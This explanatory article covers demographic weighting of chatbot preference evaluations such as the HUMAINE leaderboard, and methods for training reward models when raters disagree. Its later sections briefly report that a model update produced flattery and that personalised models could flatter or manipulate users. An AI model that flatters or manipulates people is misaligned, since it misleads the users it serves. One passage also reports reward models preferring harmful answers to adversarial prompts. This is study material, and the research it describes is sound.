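On each trait, a model's adjustments average zero across the groups, so its baseline skill weights every group equally. The researchers use the census only in the last step, when they add each adjustment multiplied by the group's share of the population. With the population shares from the earlier example, A's correction is (0.30 × 0.4 − 0.37 × 0.4)/√3, or −0.016, which barely changes its lead of 0.2. The correction is small because the population's age groups are nearly equal in size. A developer who recruits groups of about the right size needs only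 mild weights and loses little precision.

The method assumes that the adjustments add together, so that being over 55 has the same effect on a Democrat as on a Republican. Petrova and colleagues checked this against how often each combination of groups declared a tie. In the United States, the tie rates differed from the sum by at most 2 percentage points. In the United Kingdom, the largest difference was 8.5 points. However, one British combination had only 26 comparisons, so a tie rate of 11% would have a standard error of about 6 points. The check is also indirect, because groups can declare ties equally often and still prefer different models.

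### What HUMAINE found

Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28 models. Age divided people more than the other traits did. On average, a model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. The groups were of similar size, so chance alone probably doesn't explain the difference.

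Magistral Medium, from the French company Mistral, ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those 55 and over. In the United Kingdom, it ranked second and tenth among the same age groups. Gemini 2.5 Pro came first among older people in both countries, so a developer who asked only young people would have picked a different winner.

Ranks can make a small difference look large, though. Magistral Medium's score overlapped closely with those of other models below the top two, so a slight change in preferences could move it several places. Prolific's *HUMAINE*, an earlier account of the project that covered 27 models, concluded that the differences between groups weren't large enough to fundamentally change the top of the ranking.

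On trust and safety, 65% of comparisons ended in a tie, compared with 10% when people chose an overall winner. Someone who has just asked two chatbots for a recipe has little basis for saying which is more ethical. To collect 1,000 votes that favor one chatbot on trust, a developer would need nearly 2,900 comparisons. Petrova and colleagues recommend giving people situations that test trust, such as asking for advice when the stakes are high.

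Their ranking is also out of date. Bhatia (2026), in *GPT-5.6 joins the HUMAINE leaderboard*, counted 54 models by July. In Prolific's *The State of HUMAINE*, which includes a ranking based on votes up to June 2026, Gemini 2.5 Pro had fallen to fifth, behind three newer Google models and Claude Fable 5. Differences between age groups may last longer than the ranking, but a developer should check them again with current models.

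### People whom no weight can reach

HUMAINE weights answers by age, ethnicity and politics, but not by whether someone uses chatbots. It recruited all its participants through Prolific, where Zhou and colleagues had found that fewer than 5% of an American sample had never used a chatbot. But most Americans aged 50 and over never use chatbots, according to Pew Research Center (2026). If nearly all the older participants are chatbot users, weighting by age gives those users more influence and leaves older non-users with almost none.

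This can make a result worse than no weighting. In the example with 1,000 people, suppose that the 100 older participants all use chatbots, but 70% of older people in the population don't, and that 55% of those non-users would prefer A, compared with 40% of older users. A's true share among older people is then 0.3 × 40% + 0.7 × 55% = 50.5%. If younger non-users prefer A at the same rate as younger users, its true share in the whole population is 53.2%. The raw 55% was 1.8 points too high, while the weighted 49.3% is 3.9 points too low and puts the wrong model ahead.

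Pew Research Center cites two studies of online volunteers in which weighting by demographics often barely reduced bias and sometimes increased it. Pew's own test, reported in *For Weighting Online Opt-In Samples, What Matters Most?*, used more than 30,000 interviews from 2016 and 24 questions whose true answers were known from federal surveys. The average error was 8.4 points before weighting, and no method got it below 6.

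The choice of variables mattered more than the choice of weighting method. On questions about political engagement, the average error was 22.3 points. Weighting by demographics removed 2.9 points, and adding variables such as party and voter registration removed 11.7. More complex methods never beat the simplest one by more than 0.3 points on average across all the questions. For chatbots, the equivalent of voter registration is probably how often someone uses one, so developers should ask about that before they refine their weighting method.

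Weighting depends on two assumptions. The overlap condition is that every member of the target population has some chance of entering the sample. In symbols, *Adjusted Logistic Propensity Weighting Methods for Population Inference* (2020) writes it as

$$\pi_i > 0 \quad \text{for every person } i \text{ in the population},$$

where $\pi_i$ is the person's probability of taking part. The other assumption, which *Gradient-Boosted Pseudo-Weighting* (2025) calls exchangeability, is that people who take part give the same answers on average as people with the same characteristics who don't.

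If a developer weights only by age, overlap appears to hold because the sample includes people of every age, but exchangeability fails because the older participants differ from the older people who did not take part. Weighting by both age and chatbot use makes exchangeability more plausible, but overlap then clearly fails. Older non-users make up 25.9% of the population and none of the sample, so calculating their weight would mean dividing by zero.

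A nearly empty cell isn't much better. Suppose five of the 100 older participants were non-users. Each would get a weight of about 52, the five would determine a quarter of the result, and the effective sample size would fall from 531 to 71. Real surveys come close to this. *Conversational AI as a Catalyst for Informal Learning* (2025) included about 15 people who didn't use language models and more than 700 who did. With 15 people, a percentage near 50 has a standard error of 13 points.

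It also matters why people are missing. If a study reached a random subset of libraries, every library visitor had a chance of taking part. *Data integration of non-probability and probability samples with deterministic predictive mean matching* (2024) found in simulations that one standard estimator worked well in a similar situation. But older people who don't use a chatbot app have no chance of taking part in a study run only inside it.

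A developer whose sample lacks overlap has several options:

- Recruit the missing people separately and combine the results. With 1,000 users from a panel and 200 non-users whom the developer found offline, each a random sample of its group, the margin for all American adults would be about 3.8 points, even though non-users are 51% of the population.
- Narrow the claim. *Review of Quasi-Randomization Approaches for Estimation from Non-probability Samples* (2023) passes on advice from the statistician Richard Valliant to exclude groups that cannot take part from the stated population. The weights then have to change too. If 65%, 60% and 30% of the three age groups use chatbots, the users' age mix is 39/39/22, and A's share among users is 51.7%.
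- Model the missing group's answers from what it has in common with the others. This can work if the relationship is the same in both groups, but the sample can't show whether it is.
- Report what the missing people could change. In the example, older non-users are 25.9% of the population, so A's overall share could be anywhere from 38.9% to 64.8%. A leads if more than about 43% of them would prefer it, and readers can judge for themselves how likely that is.

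Asking a language model to answer as the missing people doesn't restore overlap between the sample and the population. Occhipinti and colleagues found that describing a person by two traits instead of one made the model's results worse on offensiveness, where descriptions did the most harm.

### Do demographics explain enough to be worth weighting?

Some researchers doubt that weighting by age or ethnicity achieves much, because such traits predict little about what any one person likes. The evidence for that premise is strong. *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) examined three datasets in which many people judged whether the same texts were offensive. No single trait explained more than 6.2% of the disagreement about a text. Two people from the same group agreed at most 3.1 percentage points more often than two people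 from different groups, and overall agreement was between 63% and 71%.

In *Beyond Demographics*, Orlikowski, Pei and colleagues (2025) trained a language model to predict 2,614 people's ratings of texts for qualities such as politeness and safety. Giving the model each rater's age, gender, race and education helped a little when it had already been trained on ratings by that person, but a plain identification number helped much more. For new people, the demographic details barely helped. The researchers concluded that the model had mostly used unusual combinations of traits to recognise individuals.

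HUMAINE's own data also suggest this. Prolific found that age, country, education and ethnicity together explain about 1% of the variation in how people judge, such as whether they decide on style alone or on every question at once.

A trait can explain very little about individuals and still change an average. In the example with 1,000 people, age accounts for only 2.7% of the variation in who prefers A, and guessing each person's choice from their age would be right 57% of the time. Yet weighting by age moved the result by 5.7 points and eliminated A's lead. This happens because individual quirks mostly cancel out in an average over hundreds of people, while a difference between groups remains however many people take part.

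Wang, Zhang and colleagues asked language models to predict offensiveness ratings, with and without information about the raters. Accuracy for individuals stayed at about 59% with the information, but the squared error of the average prediction for each text fell from 0.191 to as little as 0.128. Prolific, which calls demographics "weak for the individual and real in the aggregate", similarly reports that DeepSeek's models rank three to four places higher in the United States than in the United Kingdom, while Claude Opus models do the reverse.

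Group differences can also depend on what people are rating. Maurer, Linde and Lapesa (2026), in *Who and What?*, analysed two datasets of offensive and hateful text in full and found that no trait had a clear effect by itself. In one dataset, though, hateful words changed older people's ratings more than younger people's. An average over all texts could hide that difference, and a test set with few such texts would miss it. For chatbots, this is a reason to compare groups on each kind of task as well as overall.

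Groups can also differ greatly in their answers even when demographics explain little of the overall variation. In *Assessing the Reliability of LLMs Annotations in the Context of Demographic Bias* (2025), differences between tweets accounted for 92% of the variation in whether people called a tweet sexist, mainly because some tweets are plainly sexist and others plainly aren't. Demographics and chance accounted for the other 8%. Even so, the odds that a Black annotator would call a tweet sexist were 5.5 times those for a white annotator.

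The objection holds when groups barely differ, because weighting then reduces precision and corrects almost nothing. In the example, the weights raise the standard error from 1.6 to 2.2 points. For 1,000 people with that age mix, and preferences that change evenly with age, weighting reduces the total error only if the youngest and oldest groups differ by more than about 5 points. In the example they differ by 20, so weighting is worthwhile.

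Prolific prefers to explain disagreement by people's styles of judging. In the most frequently compared model pairs, a model's share of wins varied by 25 to 40 points between styles, far more than between demographic groups. But Prolific infers a person's style from their votes, so a developer can't recruit by style. Prolific acknowledges this problem and is testing whether psychological questionnaires can predict the styles. There is also no census of how common each style is.

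Most of this evidence concerns offensive language, where people may disagree for different reasons than they do about chatbot answers. It also concerns traits such as age and ethnicity, so it doesn't show whether chatbot use, the trait on which online panels differ most from the public, explains much of the disagreement.

### How to report results by group

A reader should be able to see both the overall result and what lies behind it. For the invented example, with the claim narrowed to adults who use chatbots, a developer could publish this:

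| Group | Answers | Prefer A (%) | Margin (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 18–34 | 600 | 60 | 3.9 |
| 35–54 | 300 | 50 | 5.7 |
| 55 and over | 100 | 40 | 9.6 |
| All, unweighted | 1,000 | 55.0 | 3.1 |
| All, weighted to the ages of adult users | 1,000 (effective: 801) | 51.7 | 3.5 |

Young users clearly prefer A, older users probably prefer B, and neither model has a proven lead overall. Below the table, the developer should report the weighting variables, the source of the population shares, the largest weight, and any group that could not take part.

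To claim that two groups differ, the developer needs the margin of error for the difference between them, which is larger than the margin for either group. The youngest and oldest groups differ by 20 points with a margin of about 10, so that difference is real. The middle and oldest groups differ by 10 points with a margin of 11, so that difference could be due to chance.

When models are closely matched, their scores are safer to rely on than their ranks. Bhatia writes that roughly 1,100 comparisons are enough to place a new model in a tier but not to determine its exact rank, and the HUMAINE site now groups models into tiers.

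HUMAINE also reports which groups like each model most and least, and gives each model a consistency score from 0 to 100 based on how much its results vary between groups. The worst group is useful to know, but with 22 groups, one will score low by chance. The published data has about 160 comparisons per group for each model, so even if all 22 groups had the same preferences, the lowest would typically fall 7 or 8 points below the average before any pooling. A developer should test the worst group again with new people before acting on the result. The consistency score should be reported with the model's average, since a model that every group disliked equally would score close to 100.

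## Training on feedback from groups that disagree

Weighting makes an average describe the right population, but a model trained on that average can still serve many people badly. Suppose that 60% of raters prefer blunt answers and 40% prefer answers with caveats, a split that Gârbacea (2026), in *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences*, uses to argue against averaging. If a developer pools all the labels, the Bradley–Terry model gives the blunt answer a lead of

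$$r_{\text{blunt}} - r_{\text{caveats}} = \ln\frac{0.6}{0.4} = 0.405.$$

A language model that maximises this reward is blunt with everyone, because the blunt answer always scores higher. More labels from the same raters make the 0.405 estimate more precise but don't change the model's behaviour.

Developers usually also penalise the model for drifting from its starting point. With a penalty of strength $\lambda$ and a model that starts out blunt half the time, the final odds of a blunt answer are $e^{0.405/\lambda}$ to 1. At $\lambda = 0.1$ the model is blunt 98% of the time. At $\lambda = 1$ it is blunt 60% of the time, which matches the share of raters who prefer blunt answers. But its style varies at random and not with the user, so people get the style they want 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 52% of the time, less than the 60% they would get from a model that was always blunt.

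If the raters are also unrepresentative, and only 40% of the population prefers bluntness, the lead should have been ln(0.4/0.6) = −0.405, so the learned lead has the wrong sign. This could happen if non-users, who are rare among crowdworkers, want more caveats than users do. A representative sample, or post-stratification where the sample allows it, would correct the sign. The model would then add caveats for everyone, and the share of people who get the style they want would rise from 40% to 60%. Better sampling can't raise it further, because the other 40% prefer bluntness.

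### No way of combining preferences is neutral

Adding a third answer makes the problem harder. The table gives invented scores, from 0 to 10, for how satisfied each group would be with three answers to the same question.

| Answer | People who like bluntness (60%) | People who like caveats (40%) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Blunt | 10 | 2 | 6.8 |
| Full caveats | 5 | 10 | 7.0 |
| One caveat | 6 | 6 | 6.0 |

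The blunt answer wins a majority vote, the answer with full caveats gives the highest average satisfaction, and the answer with one caveat is best for whichever group is worse off. Each of these criteria is reasonable, so the developer has to decide whether to prioritize the majority, the average or the worse-off group.

A developer who pools labels makes this choice without noticing. Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, proved that when raters compare all pairs equally often, a pooled Bradley–Terry reward ranks answers by their Borda count, the average chance that an answer beats another. Here the Borda counts are 0.6 for the blunt answer, 0.5 for one caveat and 0.4 for full caveats. The reward therefore ranks full caveats last, although they give the highest average satisfaction.

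This happens because a label records which answer someone prefers but not how strongly. Siththaranjan and colleagues give the example of a chatbot for college applicants, most of whom are from high-income families and don't want to read about the Pell Grant, an American aid programme for low-income students. If 80% of customers lose 1 point of satisfaction from reading about the grant and 20% gain 20 points, mentioning it raises average satisfaction by 3.2 points, but a reward model trained on their choices learns to score answers higher when they leave it out. If people always choose the answer they like better, no method can reliably recover average satisfaction from comparisons alone, however many there are.

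Noisy choices contain some information about strength, since people with a weak preference pick the other answer more often. *Distortion of AI Alignment* (2025) measures what is still lost as distortion, the average satisfaction from the best possible policy divided by the average satisfaction from the trained one. With unlimited labels, the best achievable guarantee for a policy that treats everyone alike is

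$$\text{distortion} \le \frac{\beta}{2}\cdot\frac{e^{\beta}+1}{e^{\beta}-1},$$

where $\beta$ measures how reliably people choose the answer they like better. If they pick a perfect answer over a worthless one 73% of the time ($\beta = 1$), the limit is 1.08. If they do so 98% of the time ($\beta = 4$), it is 2.07, so the model might provide only about half the satisfaction it could have.

Raters can also gain by lying. If the 40% who like caveats claimed to prefer one caveat to full caveats, the answer with one caveat would beat the blunt answer because its Borda count would rise to 0.7. Their satisfaction would then rise from 2 to 6.

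Gârbacea uses Arrow's theorem to argue against averaging. The theorem states that, given a short list of reasonable conditions, no method of combining rankings can satisfy every condition. She concedes that it doesn't formally apply to reward models, but the table shows the problem with averaging without relying on the theorem.

### Choosing whose judgement to predict

The simplest remedy is to reweight the raters. Suppose that everyone under 40 prefers bluntness and everyone else prefers caveats. If 60% of raters but only 40% of the population are under 40, the developer multiplies each younger rater's training penalty by 0.67 and each older rater's by 1.5. This changes bluntness's lead over caveats from 0.405 to −0.405 in log-odds. Because the weights are uneven, 1,000 labels then give about as much statistical precision as 857 equally weighted ones. Reweighting costs little, but it only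 changes which group's preference the model favors.

Jury learning makes the choice of group explicit. Gordon, Patel and colleagues (2022), in *Jury Learning*, developed it for deciding whether online comments are toxic:

1. The developer collects labels together with each rater's identifier and characteristics.
2. A model learns to predict how each individual rater would label a new comment, from the text, the rater's past labels and the rater's groups.
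3. The developer names a jury, such as six men and six women.
4. The software draws raters who fit that description, predicts their votes and combines them. It repeats this with many juries and returns the median verdict.

"Jury Learning" used 107,620 comments, each labeled by five people from a pool of 17,280 raters. Eighteen moderators of online communities then designed juries by choosing which kinds of raters should decide whether a comment is toxic. Their juries had 2.9 times as many non-white members as the pool would have supplied, and changed 14% of the verdicts. On a five-point toxicity scale, predictions of individual jurors' ratings were off by 0.62 on average, compared with 1.05 for a standard model that ignores who is rating.

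A jury still requires recruiting people, because the software can't seat a group with too few raters. The median protects against errors about a few jurors, but not against a mistake about a whole group. The jury also produces only one verdict, so if seven jurors like bluntness and five like caveats, a majority vote gives everyone a blunt answer. This is acceptable for comments, because a site has to either remove or keep each one, but a chatbot can answer two people differently.

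Jury learning has become a standard comparison for later methods, such as the one in *Modeling Annotator Disagreement with Demographic-Aware Experts and Synthetic Perspectives* (2025). Orlikowski and colleagues point out that Gordon and colleagues never tested rater identifiers without demographics, so it is unclear how much the demographics contributed.

*Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) applies the idea to reward models in a proof of concept. Its method learns a few shared reward functions and gives each rater a personal mix of them, instead of training a separate reward model for each rater. For example, if a rater's mix is 80% brevity and 20% thoroughness, an answer that scores 1.0 on brevity and −0.5 on thoroughness gets a reward of 0.7. The developer can then form a jury from these personal rewards.

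### Learning how much people disagree

An ordinary reward model gives each answer one score. In distributional preference learning, which Siththaranjan and colleagues introduced, the model estimates a spread of scores that represents how different people would judge the answer. In one version, each answer has a mean $\mu$ and a standard deviation $\sigma$, and the chance that A beats B is

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\!\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right),$$

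where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. If A leads by 1 point and both standard deviations are 1, A wins 76% of the time. If both are 3, it wins only 59%. Training adjusts the means and spreads together to make the observed choices as probable as possible.

Another version assigns probabilities to a fixed list of scores. It could reproduce the votes on the three answers in the table exactly. The blunt answer would get a high score from 60% of people and a low score from 40%, the answer with full caveats would get a high score from 40% and a low score from 60%, and the answer with one caveat would get a middling score from everyone. A cautious developer could then rank answers by the low end of their range of scores, which would favour the answer with one caveat.

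Siththaranjan and colleagues tested the method on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's preference dataset, in which raters judged some answers for helpfulness and others for harmlessness. They hid which instruction each rater had followed. In the version with means and standard deviations, the text explained 89% of the variation in scores for the helpfulness labels and 77% for the harmlessness labels, but only 53% for the two combined. The method therefore detected the conflict between the two sets of labels without information about the raters' instructions.

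They also tried prompts designed to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers. An ordinary reward model trained on the mixed labels preferred the harmful answer 25.1% of the time. Ranking by the bottom 1% of the spread reduced this to 13.4%, while accuracy on harmless prompts fell only from 68.2% to 66.2%. The benefit came from this cautious ranking, since the same model without it preferred the harmful answer 32.1% of the time.

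The hidden conflict in this test was between two instructions, so the results don't show how well the method handles disagreement between social groups. Caution can also hurt a minority. If mentioning the Pell Grant scores −1 with most students and +20 with the rest, and leaving it out scores 0 with everyone, the cautious choice is to leave it out.

### Raising the worst-off group's reward

Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, proposed training the model for whichever group it currently serves worst. Their method finds the groups from people's choices, so the developer doesn't need to know anyone's age or ethnicity:

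1. Start with several reward models and assign each rater to the one that best predicts their choices.
2. Retrain each reward model on its own raters, and repeat until nobody changes group.
3. Calculate the language model's average reward from each group's reward model.
4. Update the language model to raise the lowest of these averages, then return to step 3.

In one study, GPT-4 simulated raters with two different tastes. When the two groups were the same size, a reward model trained on their combined choices predicted 70% of the first group's choices and 67% of the second's. When the second group was ten times as large, accuracy fell to 42% for the first group, which is worse than chance, and rose to 72% for the second.

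They then trained a language model and measured how often each group would prefer it to the original. In one experiment, the worst-off method had win rates of 57.5% and 60%, compared with 56% and 52% for a pooled model trained on equal numbers of both groups. With only 50 test prompts, each rate has a standard error of about 7 points, but the worst-off method did better for both groups in all three pairs of tastes. GPT-4 was also the judge, and no real minority took part.

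The method has two other problems. First, a very small group can determine the result. In the table, the worst-off rule would still choose one caveat if only 1% of people liked caveats, and the other 99% would each lose 4 points so that the 1% could each gain 4. Second, only differences between Bradley–Terry scores matter, so adding 5 to all of one group's scores doesn't change the preferences they represent. But it can change which group appears worst off, so the developer must first put the groups' scores on a common scale.

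Later researchers have tried to soften the rule of training only for the worst-off group. *APPA* (2026) argues that this discards what the other groups contributed, and instead gives every group some weight at each step.

### Giving different people different answers

The developer can let the answer depend on who is asking, rather than choosing one answer for everyone. *Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* (Brodkey, Tamez and Roth, October 2026) describes a method for this. Each group has its own probabilities for the possible answers. A person who belongs to several groups, such as women and over-65s, gets a weighted mix of those groups' probabilities, and each comparison she makes updates the probabilities for all of her groups.

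The method needs only one comparison per person and little extra to handle more groups, but each group still needs enough members for a precise result.

Brodkey and colleagues tested their method on 3,369 people's ratings of four coffees, which they converted into one comparison per person. They then measured distortion for each of six overlapping groups, based on traits such as age, gender and coffee expertise. For the worst-served group, distortion averaged 1.08 with their method and 1.28 with a method that learned a single policy for everyone. Serving the four coffees equally often, with no learning at all, gave 1.12, which was better for the worst-served group than the single learned policy.

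The experiment uses real people's ratings and measures satisfaction directly, which few others do. But choosing among four coffees is much simpler than writing a reply, and the researchers deliberately included groups with unusual tastes. Their second test, with six answers to "Why is the sky blue?", gave similar results, but a language model supplied the ratings.

It is cheaper to tell a model the user's demographics and let it guess their judgements. Occhipinti and colleagues found that this often moves a model's judgements away from those of minorities. *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found mixed results. In one task, giving the Gemma model people's ages lowered its agreement with them from 0.248 to 0.152, but in a sentiment task, giving it people's occupation or gender helped.

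Such methods have plenty of individual variation to explain. *PEBS* (2026) trained a pooled reward model on 21,474 of PRISM's comparisons. The model correctly predicted 64% of the choices made by people outside its training data, only about three percentage points more than a model one-fourteenth its size. Some of the remaining errors must come from careless or inconsistent choices, but individual taste probably accounts for many. *PEBS* proposes a correction for each rater.

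Companies already have some of what they need to personalise answers. Brodkey and colleagues mention custom instructions, settings and some chatbots' memory of earlier conversations. Far less is publicly known about how companies resolve disagreements between raters during training. *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2026) states that all the leading laboratories use human preference labels, which leaves open whose preferences prevail. Meta built the Community Alignment dataset to capture disagreement, but publishing it doesn't show how Meta trains its products.

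### Models trained on different groups' feedback

Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) ran the most direct experiment on real people's disagreements, in *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment*. They recruited 1,095 people on Prolific, 563 in the United States and 525 in Germany (the rest didn't give a country). Each person rated five answers on toxicity, emotional awareness, sensitivity, stereotyping and helpfulness, for 27,375 ratings in total. The prompts all concerned gender, and the answers came from an old model without safety training. All the raters rated items from the same pool of 1,761 prompts and answers, so topic is unlikely to explain differences between groups.

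At least two people rated each answer, and they disagreed in 85% of cases. Men rated answers as less toxic than women did. Ratings of emotional awareness were higher among conservatives than liberals, and higher among Black participants than white participants.

The researchers then trained separate copies of seven open models on equal numbers of ratings from each group, and had GPT-4o-mini score the results:

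- Models trained on women's ratings were about 3.5 percentage points less toxic than those trained on men's.
- Models trained on liberals' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on conservatives'.
- Models trained on white participants' ratings scored about 5 points higher on emotional awareness than those trained on Black participants'.

Training on one quality had no clear effect on the other. For example, a model trained on women's feedback about toxicity was no more or less emotionally aware than one trained on men's.

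These results show that a model's behaviour can depend on whose feedback it is trained on. They don't show that a model trained on a group's own ratings serves that group better, because no group judged the finished models. GPT-4o-mini judged emotional awareness instead. It agreed with human experts 85% of the time, but its judgments may be closer to some groups' standards than to others'. Black participants might well have preferred the model that scored lower.

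The treatment of conflicting ratings had a larger effect than the choice of group:

| Treatment of conflicting ratings | Fall in toxicity (points) |
|---|---|
| Keep every rating | 24.2 |
| Use the average | 22.9 |
| Use the majority's rating | 15.8 |
| Use one rating at random | 14.6 |
| Keep only unanimous cases | 3.9 |

Keeping every rating also gives the model more training examples, which could explain why it worked best. But averaging worked almost as well, even though it leaves only one rating per answer, as a majority vote does. The average therefore probably preserves useful information that a majority vote discards, such as that one person in three found an answer very toxic. The poor result from training only on unanimous cases is less informative, because only about 15% of the answers were left to train on.

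The study is also narrow, with only 138 Black participants and 46 participants over 60. People within the same group disagreed a lot about toxicity too. Agreement within groups was between 0.33 and 0.44, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The closest experiments from 2026 use PRISM, with different designs. *Democratic Preference Alignment via Sortition-Weighted RLHF* (2026) borrows from sortition, the practice of choosing citizens' panels by lot. It compares the resulting models with models trained on all raters or on a representative American subset. *Steerable Cultural Preference Optimization of Reward Models* (2026) trains a reward model for each country and compares its scores with that country's answers to opinion surveys. This comparison is a better test of whether a model reflects a group than a single judge's score.

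A developer could test whether people prefer a model trained on their own group's feedback by having members of each group compare it with a model trained on feedback from all the groups, without knowing which is which. About 190 people per group, making one comparison each, would be enough to detect a 60% preference for the group's own model.

### One standard, group standards or personal ones

Gârbacea argues that models should learn individual preferences, because the "average user" they now serve may not exist. A simple calculation supports her. If people split 60/40 on each of bluntness, formality and length, and the three preferences are independent, a model that follows the majority on all three fully suits only 21.6% of people (0.6³). She also cites 15–30% gains from personalisation on LaMP, a benchmark of tasks such as writing a headline in a particular person's style.

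She calls personalisation a Pareto improvement, meaning that it helps some people and harms nobody. That is true only if the model guesses people's tastes correctly. Suppose it does so 80% of the time for the groups in the table, and otherwise gives people the other group's favourite. People who like caveats then average 8.4, up from 2 with a blunt model, but the majority, who like bluntness, drop from 10 to 9. This is probably still a good trade.

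Gârbacea's paper answers several objections to personalization, including fragmentation. If everyone's model behaves differently, regulators can't easily audit the models, and people lose a shared standard for how they should behave. Gârbacea proposes "bounded personalization", in which tone, format and level of detail vary, facts and safety rules stay the same for everyone, and value-laden topics get extra safeguards. This seems right for most requests, but someone still has to decide what can vary. Some caveats are a matter of style, but a person who dislikes caveats should still be warned that two medicines are dangerous together.

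Another objection is that a model with information about what someone likes can flatter or manipulate them more effectively. Gârbacea accepts this danger and adds that a model which satisfies people's present views too well might keep them from changing their minds. She replies that a model with one standard also influences people, by making them more alike, and cites a study in which heavy use of language models led to nearly 70% more essays that stayed neutral on contested questions. The GPT-4o update also shows that ratings from a whole user base can produce flattery, so a shared standard does not protect against it. But a model with a detailed record of someone's doubts has more information it could use to flatter or manipulate them, and nobody has yet shown that Gârbacea's proposed safeguards, such as requiring some diversity of viewpoints, would prevent this.

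Privacy is hard to reconcile with personalisation because even harmless-looking preferences can reveal someone's politics, health or finances. Gârbacea recommends collecting as little as possible and letting people see, correct and delete what the system has learned. These measures would help, but people who delete their profile, or never agree to one, get less personalisation. Many non-users worry about their personal information, so they may benefit least from personalisation.

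The disagreement within groups that Ali and colleagues found is a strong argument against setting standards for whole groups, even though such standards need less information about each person. If 55% of older people want caveats and the model gives them to every older person, it serves the other 45% badly because of their age. Group standards make more sense when the group has a shared rule, such as a country's law or a forum's code of conduct.

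Whether groups that disagree need a shared standard depends largely on who bears the consequences of an answer. They need one when a single decision affects many people, as when a site removes a comment, or when an answer could hurt someone other than the asker. A shared standard for length and tone has few advantages besides simplicity when only the asker will read the answer.

Personalised models still need representative labels. A newcomer has no history, so the model has to start from a default learned from other people's labels. The chatbot could ask newcomers whether they want short answers or fuller ones with caveats, which would require no guessing and very little personal data. Those who skip the question would still get the default.
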